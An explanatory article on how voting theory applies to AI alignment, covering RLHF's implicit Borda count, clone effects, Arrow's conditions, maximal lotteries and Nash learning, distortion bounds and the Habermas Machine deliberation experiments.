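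Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company whose chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for students from poorer families. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but it could deprive a poorer student of the chance to get a degree.

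The "voters" can also be criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model fitted only to the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response above the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for a model fitted only to the harmlessness labels and 25% for a model fitted to both without information about which criterion applied. The researchers then estimated a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. When they judged responses by the bottom of that range, the rate fell to 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

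### Why the scores follow the Borda count

To isolate the voting rule, suppose developers know how everyone would judge every pair of responses to one prompt, and can give each response any score they like. Let p(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. Making the choices as probable as possible means minimizing a loss, which for each pair is

−p(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(z, y) log σ(r(z) − r(y)).

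If r(y) rises slightly, this loss changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z), which is the predicted share for y minus its actual share. At the best fit, no small change in r(y) can reduce the total loss, so these differences must cancel out over all of y's rivals:

sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z of p(y, z).

The right-hand side is y's Borda total divided by the number of voters, because a Borda total is the sum of an option's votes in all its pairwise contests. Adding 1/2 to both sides, for y's contest with itself, makes the left-hand side the same strictly increasing function of the response's own score for every response. One response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda total.

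Condorcet's example with 81 voters and three options makes a good test. If C's score is set at 0, the best fit gives A 1.29 and B 1.44. These scores predict the following shares:

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50.6% | 46.3% |
| A over C | 74.1% | 78.4% |
| B over C | 85.2% | 80.8% |

All three predictions are wrong, but the errors cancel for each response. For example, A's two shares add up to 124.7% in both columns. The reward model therefore ranks B first, as the Borda count does, although A is the Condorcet winner.

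If everyone prefers one response to all the others, the loss keeps falling as that response's score rises, so no set of scores minimizes it. Developers can prevent this by adding a small penalty for extreme scores. The penalty adds a multiple of r(y) to the left-hand side of the equation. That side still rises with r(y), so the ranking remains the Borda ranking.

Halpern and colleagues trace the result's central equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Several people rediscovered it, including Bradley and Terry. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the link to the Borda count for RLHF and pointed out that people who label responses have the same incentive to misreport their preferences as voters in a Borda election.

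Readers persuaded by Saari's case for the Borda count may welcome the result. Halpern and colleagues note that the rule favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, and that its critics expect it to reward blandness. Training can also magnify a narrow lead. In the example, B leads A by only 0.15. If the original model was equally likely to give either response, training with β = 1 makes B 1.16 times as likely as A, but β = 20 makes it about 20 times as likely.

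### Who chooses the rivals

In RLHF, a response's Borda score is its average success against the responses that developers happen to sample. The ranking therefore depends on how often each rival appears, unlike in an election where every candidate is on every ballot.

In Condorcet's example, B leads only because it does better than A against C. Suppose developers draw both responses in each comparison at random, C makes up a share c of the draws, and a response compared with itself gets half a win. B's average success then exceeds A's by (19c − 1)/162. With everyone's preferences unchanged, B scores higher if C makes up more than one draw in 19, and A scores higher if C makes up less.

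Developers can also change the voting rule before they fit anything, through a step that looks like routine data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority's labels as noise. Every p(y, z) then becomes 1 or 0, and the sum on the right-hand side becomes the number of pairwise contests that y wins. Ranking options by that number is Copeland's rule, which always puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one. In Condorcet's example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first.

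### A near-copy that changes the winner

Suppose five people compare responses A and B. Three prefer A, so A wins. The developers then add B*, a copy of B with one clumsy phrase, and all five people rank it just below B:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | B* |
| 2 | B | B* | A |

With 2, 1 and 0 points, A gets 6, B gets 7 and B* gets 2, so B now wins. The two people who prefer B rank B* between B and A, which doubles B's lead on their ballots. A's lead on the other three ballots stays the same. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these ballots gives B a score 0.31 higher than A's. The formula then predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but 60% prefer A.

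B* is a clone, an option nearly identical to an existing one. Clones are rare in elections but common in RLHF, because language models tend to produce a few basic answers in many different wordings. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of wordings depends more on how developers sample than on what people want.

Even copies that nobody can tell apart can change the result, because they alter how often each rival appears. If the sample in Condorcet's example contained one version of C and a total of 19 versions of A and B, C would be drawn only one time in 20, and A would overtake B.

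Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose a weighted loss as a remedy. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight w(y) is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. The new loss is

−(sum over pairs of w(y) w(z) p(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))) + (λ/2) (sum over y of w(y) r(y)²),

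where the first sum counts each pair in both orders and λ sets the size of the penalty for extreme scores. Near-copies divide up a region that a single response would otherwise have had to itself, so adding more of them hardly affects anyone else. In one illustration, three responses lie at three corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A fourth response close to the last one takes over most of its weight. Together the two have 0.42, and the other two responses keep 0.34 and 0.24.

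Procaccia and colleagues prove that a copy then changes the scores as little as one likes, provided it is close enough to the original. The proof assumes that the data give the true share of people who prefer each response in every pair, and that each person's opinion changes only gradually across the space. Under the second assumption, people who choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula would pick between B and a very close copy almost at random.

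The five people above break the second assumption, because all of them prefer B to B*. If A has a weight of 1/2 and the two copies have 1/4 each, B's weighted average success is 0.575 and A's is 0.55, so B still wins. How much this matters depends on whether distance in the space matches what people care about. For example, adding "not" to a response may barely move it in the space but can reverse its meaning.

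Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on descriptions of Paris. They used a language model to write the descriptions and to play three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, descriptions about romance scored highest until the researchers added near-copies, and then descriptions about art scored highest. The weighted loss gave much the same scores with and without the near-copies. The test used one prompt and simulated readers, so it confirms that clones can matter but doesn't show how often they do.

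### Scoring a response below one that everybody likes less

The Borda count never ranks y below z if every voter prefers y to z. Any voter who ranks z above a third option also ranks y above it, so y does at least as well as z against every other option and beats z unanimously. A reward model that can set each response's score independently has the same guarantee. But a real reward model has to score an unlimited number of possible responses with a limited number of parameters, so changing one score changes others.

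Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that this can break the guarantee. They studied linear reward models, which describe each response by a list of measurements and use a weighted sum of these as its score. The following example is a smaller version of theirs, with measurements taken relative to response C:

| Response | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
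| A | 200 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 100 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 1 |

Four people care twice as much about warmth as about detail. For them A is worth 400, B 300, D 1 and C 0, so they rank the responses A, B, D, C. A fifth person doesn't care about warmth and wants as little detail as possible, so this person ranks them D, C, B, A. A linear model could reproduce either ranking exactly. All five people prefer D to C.

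When developers fit one linear model to all five people, however, detail gets about twice as much weight as warmth. A and B differ only in detail, and four of the five people prefer A, so detail needs a substantial positive weight. That weight also accounts for most of B's lead over C, which leaves little for warmth to explain. D has one point less detail than C and one point more warmth, so it scores lower. To put D above C, the model would have to give warmth more weight than detail. That would improve its prediction for this pair only slightly and worsen its predictions for the other pairs, which differ by a hundred points or more.

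The fitted ranking also contradicts the majority's, since four of the five people share the ranking A, B, D, C and the model returns A, B, C, D. Ge and colleagues proved that both failures can occur under a broad class of convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

### What later work repairs

Ge and colleagues showed that a model fitted using only the majority's choice for each pair reproduces the majority ranking whenever there is one and a linear model can express it. But no rule for linear models that uses only which response wins each pair can always respect unanimous preferences.

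They therefore designed a different procedure, which first excludes every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. Among the remaining rankings that a linear model can produce, it finds the responses that can come first and puts the one with the highest Copeland score there. It then fills second place the same way, and so on. In the example this returns A, B, D, C. The procedure is computationally efficient, but it departs from the usual practice of minimizing a loss. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm for linear reward models that is closer to ordinary training. On both artificial and real data, it violates unanimity and majority rankings less often than Bradley–Terry does, though it does not rule out such violations.

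A more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that unanimity can still fail for reward models that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, if their parameters are suitably bounded. More flexible models need larger counterexamples. The construction for polynomials uses 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the problem extends to deeper networks and to the transformers that underlie language models.

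They had more success changing the data. In a linear model, a comparison between two responses has a direction (which measurements differ, and in what proportion) and a length (how much they differ). Hollender and Kraiczy proved that a linear model respects every unanimous preference, even for pairs that nobody compared, if at least two voters differ and the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths. Covering all directions evenly does not guarantee this by itself. In the example, making the lengths equal is enough to put D above C, because the comparison between them then counts as much as the others.

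Developers can equalize lengths by rescaling, but covering the directions evenly may require new comparisons. The proof assumes perfectly even coverage. The method still doesn't guarantee that the fit will follow the majority, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it should. If 51% of voters want one direction and 49% want another, following the majority means ignoring the minority completely, and a small change in numbers reverses the result.

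Hollender and Kraiczy accept that a large group of people almost never agrees unanimously, but they also apply their results to principles. Under Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model compares responses according to written principles. If each principle counts as a voter, there may be few enough voters for all of them to agree. A rule that fails unanimity can then give the higher score to a response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than the alternative.

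### Which of Arrow's conditions hold

With free scores, fitting a reward model to everyone's comparisons meets four of Arrow's five conditions. A model with limited parameters can lose one more:

| Condition | Free score for each response | Limited model |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Holds | Holds |
| Social ordering | Holds | Holds |
| Weak Pareto | Holds | Can fail |
| Non-dictatorship | Holds | Holds |
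| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | Fails | Fails |

The procedure gives a result for any set of rankings, as long as a small penalty keeps the scores finite. It has no dictator because it gives everybody's comparisons equal weight. The example with B* shows why IIA fails. A would have won by 8 points to 7 if the two people who prefer B had ranked the responses B, A, B* instead of B, B*, A, even though nobody would have changed their order of A and B.

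Social ordering holds because ranking responses by score cannot produce a cycle. If people's combined preferences form the three-voter cycle, the best fit gives all three responses the same score. It therefore predicts an even split for every pair, although each pair actually splits two to one.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) divide a reward model's error into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and the other from preferences that no set of scores can fit. A more detailed description of the responses reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it reveals preference cycles that a cruder description hides. In their experiments, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. This probably reflects imperfect training, since a more detailed model could always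 copy the scores of a cruder one. Methods that work directly with the pairwise results do not have to fit a cycle with a single set of scores.

### Does the theorem rule out democratic alignment?

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) uses Arrow's theorem to argue that RLHF faces a fundamental limit. The paper concludes that "there is no unique voting protocol" for aligning AI systems with everyone through a democratic process. It recommends that developers disclose which voting rule they use and build systems for particular groups of users rather than for everybody.

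The conclusion doesn't match the theorem. Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions, not that several acceptable procedures exist and none is uniquely right. Mishra takes democratic norms to mean treating everyone equally, and the Borda count does that. It violates IIA, but someone would have to show that IIA is essential to democracy before that violation could make democratic alignment impossible.

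Mishra's illustration of conflicting rules has a similar problem. Suppose 30% of people rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Plurality chooses output 2, which has the most first places, not output 1 as Mishra says. Simple majority rule doesn't choose anything, because the pairwise majorities form a cycle, though Mishra says it chooses output 2. The Borda count also chooses output 2, and so would a reward model that can give each output any score.

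The paper's second argument uses Sen's conflict between unanimity and private choices to conclude that "any AI agent built using RLHF will be misaligned with every user" in some respect. Sen's theorem is weaker, showing only that the conflict arises for some combinations of preferences. It does not arise in Mishra's own example, where one person ranks three statements about a political party 3, 1, 2 and another ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting their individual rights means putting 3 above 1 and 2 above 3. The ranking 2, 3, 1 does both and also respects their only unanimous preference, 3 over 1.

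Conitzer and colleagues argue that a group that works from rankings and wants to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes must weaken IIA, which leaves many usable procedures. These can produce different winners. In an example with 23 voters, the Borda count, instant runoff and a method for resolving cycles each put a different option first. They also raise three questions that Arrow's theorem doesn't answer: who should give feedback, what form it should take, and whether everyone's should count equally. For example, a developer might reasonably give more weight to experts on some topics.

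Mishra's recommendation that developers disclose their voting rule still holds despite these objections, and the Borda result strengthens the case for it. A developer who believes that fitting a reward model is only a statistical step may not realize there is a rule to disclose. Full disclosure would also include how the responses were sampled and whether anyone reduced the labels to majority choices.

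### Whether preferences are the right input

Some critics question the ballots as well as the count, partly because comparisons don't record how much people care. If the richer students mildly dislike reading about grants and the poorer ones badly need to, the labels are the same as if both groups cared equally. Procaccia and colleagues proved that no method working from comparisons can always recover people's average valuation, even with unlimited data and only two people judging two responses. Sen made the same complaint about rankings. Developers could collect other evidence, such as how long people take to choose, but that would also need interpretation.

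People may also have no settled preference to report. Conitzer and colleagues cite research in which people became indecisive when asked for moral judgements about allocating kidneys. Correcting the labels for such effects assumes that "true" values lie behind them. Conitzer and colleagues doubt that such values necessarily exist, and warn that someone could use the corrections to remove inconvenient feedback.

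In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. Developers would then avoid treating a quick choice between two responses as a statement of someone's values, but they would still need a voting rule because people also disagree about standards. Arrow's theorem also applies to procedures that combine people's rankings of three or more proposed standards.

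## Voting rules chosen explicitly for AI systems

Standard RLHF implicitly applies a Borda count, but some researchers have chosen a voting rule first and built a system around it. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards a maximal lottery, which chooses among responses at random with probabilities that depend on the pairwise majorities. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for people who disagree, ranks its drafts with the Schulze method. Both rules elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, but when the majorities form a cycle at the top, the maximal lottery randomizes while the Schulze method still produces a ranking.

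### A lottery that no response beats

Suppose 100 people rank three responses to the same prompt:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | A | B | C |
| 25 | B | C | A |
| 20 | C | A | B |
| 20 | C | B | A |

Response A beats B by 55 to 45, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 65 to 35. As shares of the group, the margins are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If a model always gives the same response, a majority would prefer one of the others.

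A maximal lottery can be explained with a game in which two players each name a response in secret and a randomly chosen person picks the one they like better. A player who always names A will lose more often than not to an opponent who names C, so it is better to be unpredictable, as in rock-paper-scissors. A maximal lottery gives each response a probability, and a player who chooses with those probabilities does at least as well as the opponent on average, whatever the opponent names. If both players use it, neither can gain by changing, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

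In symbols, let M(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A lottery that gives each response x the probability p(x) is maximal if, for every response y,

sum over x of p(x) M(x, y) ≥ 0.

In the example, the maximal lottery gives A a probability of 1/3, B 1/2 and C 1/6. Its average margin against each response is zero:

| Opponent names | When the lottery gives A | When it gives B | When it gives C | Average margin |
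|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 × (−0.1) = −0.05 | 1/6 × 0.3 = 0.05 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.033 | 0 | 1/6 × (−0.2) = −0.033 | 0 |
| C | 1/3 × (−0.3) = −0.1 | 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Any other lottery over the responses scores an average of these zeros against this one, so none beats it either. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

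These probabilities do not measure support. C has the most first places, 40, but the lowest probability, while B has the fewest, 25, and is chosen half the time. B's high probability offsets A's heavy losses to C. The lottery also does not protect minorities in general, because if 51% of people prefer one response to every other, it gives that response every time.

### Training a model to play the game

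*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) turns this game into a training method. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer the first. The language model then learns to produce responses that win these comparisons. In one variant, its opponent is a blend of the current and original models, and in another, the opponent is an average of its past versions. As in RLHF, a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Without that penalty, the equilibrium for each prompt is a maximal lottery.

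A preference model can represent a cycle, and it depends much less than a reward model on which responses developers sample. In Condorcet's example with 81 voters, the reward model's first choice depends on the sample, but the maximal lottery always chooses A, the Condorcet winner.

Munos and colleagues also show that a lottery can respond more smoothly than RLHF to small changes in the population. Suppose each of three groups cares about only one comparison and picks at random in the others. If 32% of people prefer B to A, 34% prefer A to C and 34% prefer C to B, RLHF without a penalty always produces A. If the shares shift to 34%, 33% and 33%, it always produces B. The maximal lottery changes only slightly, from 34% A, 34% B and 32% C to 33%, 33% and 34%.

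### Arrow's conditions with lotteries

A lottery seems to escape Arrow's theorem, and Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, work out what the escape costs. They let the group choose any lottery over the options, and extend Arrow's conditions to preferences between lotteries:

| Condition | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Voters may rank the options in any way, but each ranking fixes how the voter compares lotteries. |
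| Social ordering | The group's preferences may contain cycles, but there is always a lottery that nothing beats. |
| Weak Pareto | Holds. |
| Non-dictatorship | Holds, because the rule treats all voters equally. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | Holds for lotteries too. The group's preferences among lotteries over some of the options depend only on voters' preferences among those lotteries. |

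Arrow's theorem therefore still holds, because this approach drops the social ordering condition. Without chance, relaxing that condition led to Gibbard's vetoes or to cycles with no best option. Allowing chance adds enough possible outcomes that one is always unbeaten. Brandl and Brandt prove that only one rule meets the modified conditions and treats voters equally, and its best outcomes are the maximal lotteries. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) applies this result to language models.

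The restriction on how voters compare lotteries is more troubling. If one option is drawn from each of two lotteries, a voter must prefer the lottery that is more likely to give the better option. Someone who ranks the options A, B, C must therefore prefer a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C to getting B for certain. That is unreasonable if A is only slightly better than B and C is a dangerous answer to a medical question. Brandl and Brandt show that if voters instead weigh chances by how much they value each option, equal treatment and Arrow's conditions are compatible only when every voter divides the options into two classes, such as good and bad, in which case the rule is approval voting.

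The probabilities can also stand for shares of something divisible. In Brandl and Brandt's example, 100 delegates must choose among four budgets. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10, and the best mixture is one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C. The delegates can average the budgets in those proportions instead of drawing lots. Education then gets 25% of the money and the military 18.3%. The fourth budget gets no weight, so withdrawing it would not change the result.

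### How likely cycles are among responses

Developers have more reason to prefer Nash learning if cycles are common. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that when a fixed number of people, at least three, judge the responses to a prompt, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. In their model, each response has a positive weight that stays between two fixed limits. Each person independently draws a first choice with probabilities proportional to the weights, then draws a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. With n responses, the probability of no cycle is at most c₁e^(−c₂n), where the positive constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of people and the limits on the weights.

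When majority preferences form a cycle, no reward model can agree with every majority, but the cycle may not include the best response. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all, so the maximal lottery always gives the fourth. They prove that, without ties, the lottery mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. In their model, the probability of a Condorcet winner also shrinks towards zero as responses are added, but much more slowly. With three people, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses, so having 100 times as many responses makes a Condorcet winner about a tenth as likely.

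The proof is less damaging to reward models than it sounds. It assumes that a person prefers y to z with probability λ(y) / (λ(y) + λ(z)), where λ is a response's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so one set of scores describes the whole population perfectly. If the number of responses is fixed and their weights all differ, then as more people judge them, the probability that the majorities follow the weights and contain no cycle approaches 1. The cycles in Liu and colleagues' proof therefore result from small panels, as do many of the failures to find a Condorcet winner in online polls. Small panels are common in practice, but a cycle in one does not show that the wider public's preferences are cyclic.

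### The most that comparisons can lose

Comparisons also leave out how strongly people prefer one response to another. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much a training method can lose as a result. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and assume that utilities are comparable between people, an assumption Arrow rejected. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means the method can deliver as little as half the best achievable average utility.

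Gölz and colleagues assume that a person with utilities u(x) and u(y) prefers x with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula and η measures how reliably people choose what they value more. Some loss is unavoidable even with unlimited comparisons. Suppose η is 5, about 20% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, and the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority picks A 99% of the time, while the majority's preference is so weak that it picks the other response only 62% of the time. A then wins about half its comparisons, as does every other response.

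If each person judges only one pair, no method can identify A from these results. A has an average utility of 0.2, while the others have 0.08. When there are many responses, a method that picks one without information about which is A will almost certainly miss it, and the average utility will be lower by a factor of about 2.5.

No method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

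when there are many responses and each person judges one pair. Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this. For RLHF without a penalty, which always produces the Borda winner, Gölz and colleagues prove only that the distortion is at most D²:

| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of maximal lotteries (D) | Upper limit for the Borda count (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
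| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true figure for the Borda count may be well below D², but for large η it is at least about η, which is twice the figure for maximal lotteries. When people choose less reliably, the two rules have almost the same guarantee.

The proof for maximal lotteries is short. For any utilities between 0 and 1, the chance that a person prefers x to y is at most

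1/2 + (η/4) u(x) − (σ(η) − 1/2) u(y).

Let x be a response drawn from the lottery and y the response with the highest average utility. Averaged over everyone, x beats y at least half the time, so η/4 times the lottery's average utility must be at least (σ(η) − 1/2) times y's. The average utility of y is therefore at most (η/4) / (σ(η) − 1/2) = D times the lottery's.

The gap between Nash learning and RLHF widens when a penalty keeps the model near its original behaviour. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, measured against the best model that strays no further from that behaviour, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η. This happens when most comparisons involve a response that the original model almost never gives, because the reward model then fits those comparisons well and can inaccurately score the responses that the model does give. With some ways of pairing responses,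 the distortion has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be if developers draw the comparisons from the original model, which would avoid this mismatch.

These are worst cases for average utility, which can be high even when one group does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies guarantees for separate groups.

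### What a lottery costs in use

A model that follows a lottery gives different answers to the same question. That may suit a request for an opinion or a story idea, but not a decision about whether two identical posts break a website's rules. RLHF also leaves some variety in practice, because its penalty keeps the trained model close to the original, but that variety comes from the original model and not from disagreement among people.

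With maximal lotteries, exact copies never change a response's combined probability. In the clone example from the previous section, A still wins because three of the five people prefer it to both copies of B. But Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can change the lottery however close they are. Suppose developers add B′ to the three-way cycle, and people treat it just like B except that 50.1% prefer it to B. B′ takes over B's entire probability of 1/2, so B is never chosen. This is harmless if B and B′ have the same meaning. But when two different answers are almost equally popular, slightly better wording can make one the Condorcet winner and reduce the other's probability to zero.

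The evidence from training is more limited than the theory. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize texts and had another language model judge them against an RLHF model. They considered the results promising, but a summary involves fewer competing values than a political question, and the judge was not a group of people. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that training a model against itself may be unstable and proposes a stabilized method that also worked in tests on language models.

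Maximal lotteries can also reward people for misreporting their preferences. In the three-way cycle, the 20 people who rank the responses C, A, B face a 1/2 chance of getting B, their last choice. If they pretend to prefer A to C, A beats both B and C by 55 to 45 and is certain to be chosen. They give up a 1/6 chance of C to avoid B, which is worthwhile unless they prefer C to A more than three times as strongly as they prefer A to B.

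### Rules that people cannot manipulate

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) look for rules under which nobody gains by lying. They consider a model that will face many choices between two responses. Each person's utility from a response is a weighted sum of its measured features, and each person cares about their average utility over all these choices.

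One solution is to hold a separate majority vote on each choice. The rule uses a person's reported preferences only to determine which response they would vote for, so exaggeration has no effect. A false report can only turn their vote against the response they want. Another solution is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences on every choice. Under both rules, if everybody has the same preferences, the model follows them.

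These rules are compatible with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because one restricts the preferences people can have and the other uses chance. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove, more generally, that a rule is safe from manipulation exactly when it in effect uses only the other people's reports to set a menu of possible model behaviours for each person, then gives that person their favourite from it.

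Random dictatorship need not put any individual in control. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give everyone the same average utility as drawing a dictator at random, either exactly or to any desired precision. Ordinary RLHF amounts to a random dictatorship in the special case where people always choose the response they prefer and their chances of labelling a comparison do not depend on its topic.

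The drawback of both rules is that they don't account for how much people care. In the example with the passionate 20%, A loses a majority vote by 80 to 20, although it has the higher average utility. Random dictatorship chooses A only a fifth of the time. Real labels also contain mistakes, which Wojtowicz and colleagues leave aside. They do describe the Median-of-MLEs, a rule by Kleine Buening and colleagues that learns from noisy labels but resists manipulation only approximately.

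### The Habermas Machine

Nash learning produces a model for everybody to use, whereas *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system meant to help one small group at a time agree on a text. They named the system after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions.

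Typically, five people each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model uses these paragraphs to draft group statements, for example 32 of them. Another predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings to select which statements the group sees. The participants then rank those statements, and the same method picks a winner. They write private critiques of the winner, the machine drafts revised statements, and the group votes again. Finally, everyone chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

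The Schulze method looks for chains of majorities. A chain is as strong as its weakest majority, and x finishes above y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than the strongest chain back. Applied to the 100 people and three responses above, it gives:

| Pair | Strongest chain from the first to the second | Strongest chain back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A beats B: 55 | B beats C, C beats A: 60 | B above A |
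| B and C | B beats C: 60 | C beats A, A beats B: 55 | B above C |
| C and A | C beats A: 65 | A beats B, B beats C: 55 | C above A |

The ranking is B, C, A, which goes against only the narrowest majority, as Condorcet advised for three candidates. The method also works for longer lists. It always returns a ranking, possibly with ties, satisfies weak Pareto, and has no dictator, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate IIA.

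A fixed winner suits this task because the group needs one text to criticize. Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that would keep very similar drafts from splitting the vote, as the Schulze method does. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that an earlier version of the machine combined predicted levels of satisfaction. They point out that this requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences and may reward participants who exaggerate.

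### What the experiments found

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's. The other members preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, but they had instructions and could earn a bonus. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but people still endorsed the machine's more strongly after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

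In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. To check whether people simply favoured a text they had worked on, another experiment compared revisions that used the critiques with revisions that ignored them. Groups ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher.

Group agreement, the gap between the percentages on each side of an issue, also rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change when people only read and rated one another's opinions, but it rose in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the benefit may come from mediation rather than from AI.

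On average, the minority made up 29% of a divided group. An analysis of the texts found that minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones. But opinions moved more towards the majority than away from it. These results are compatible, since a statement can give minority opinions substantial weight and still persuade some people in the minority to change sides.

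The machine also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. After discussion, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert testimony and the machine does not check facts, so participants could agree on a poorly informed statement.

Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system and found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements. This result supports predicting people's rankings and combining them, but it does not show that the Schulze method does better than other sensible rules.

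### Disputes over consensus, and later work

Some critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, so a machine that maximizes agreement may undermine the free discussion he valued. Palomo Hernández argues that the machine's target, training data and voting rule all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation, whereas the machine's users never talk to one another.

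The 2024 paper already addresses part of this criticism. People can endorse a statement that describes their disagreement fairly, so a high approval rating need not mean that they agree on the issue. This is a good answer to the charge that the machine must hide disagreement, but approval ratings can't show whether people would have learned more from arguing face to face.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues focus on the simulated ballots. A wrong prediction has the same effect as a misread ballot, and predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. The voting rule would then weigh all ballots equally, but some ballots would reflect their voters' views less accurately. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings. The drafts also matter, because a voting rule can only select a compromise that the machine has written.

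Tessler and colleagues warn that a statement written to please thousands of people may be short and bland, and would be hard to check against all their opinions. They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the tables in clusters of ten. People could inspect the statements at every stage, but the division into tables might affect the result. For example, if nine people sat at three tables of three and each stage followed its majority, four people could prevail by winning two of the tables 2 to 1.

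*Habermolt* (2026) notes that size is also limited by the need for participants to read, write and come back for each round. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. The Habermas Machine predicts people's rankings, but people then vote and can overrule its predictions. The more of the discussion people delegate, the more the result depends on how accurately their representatives reflect their views.
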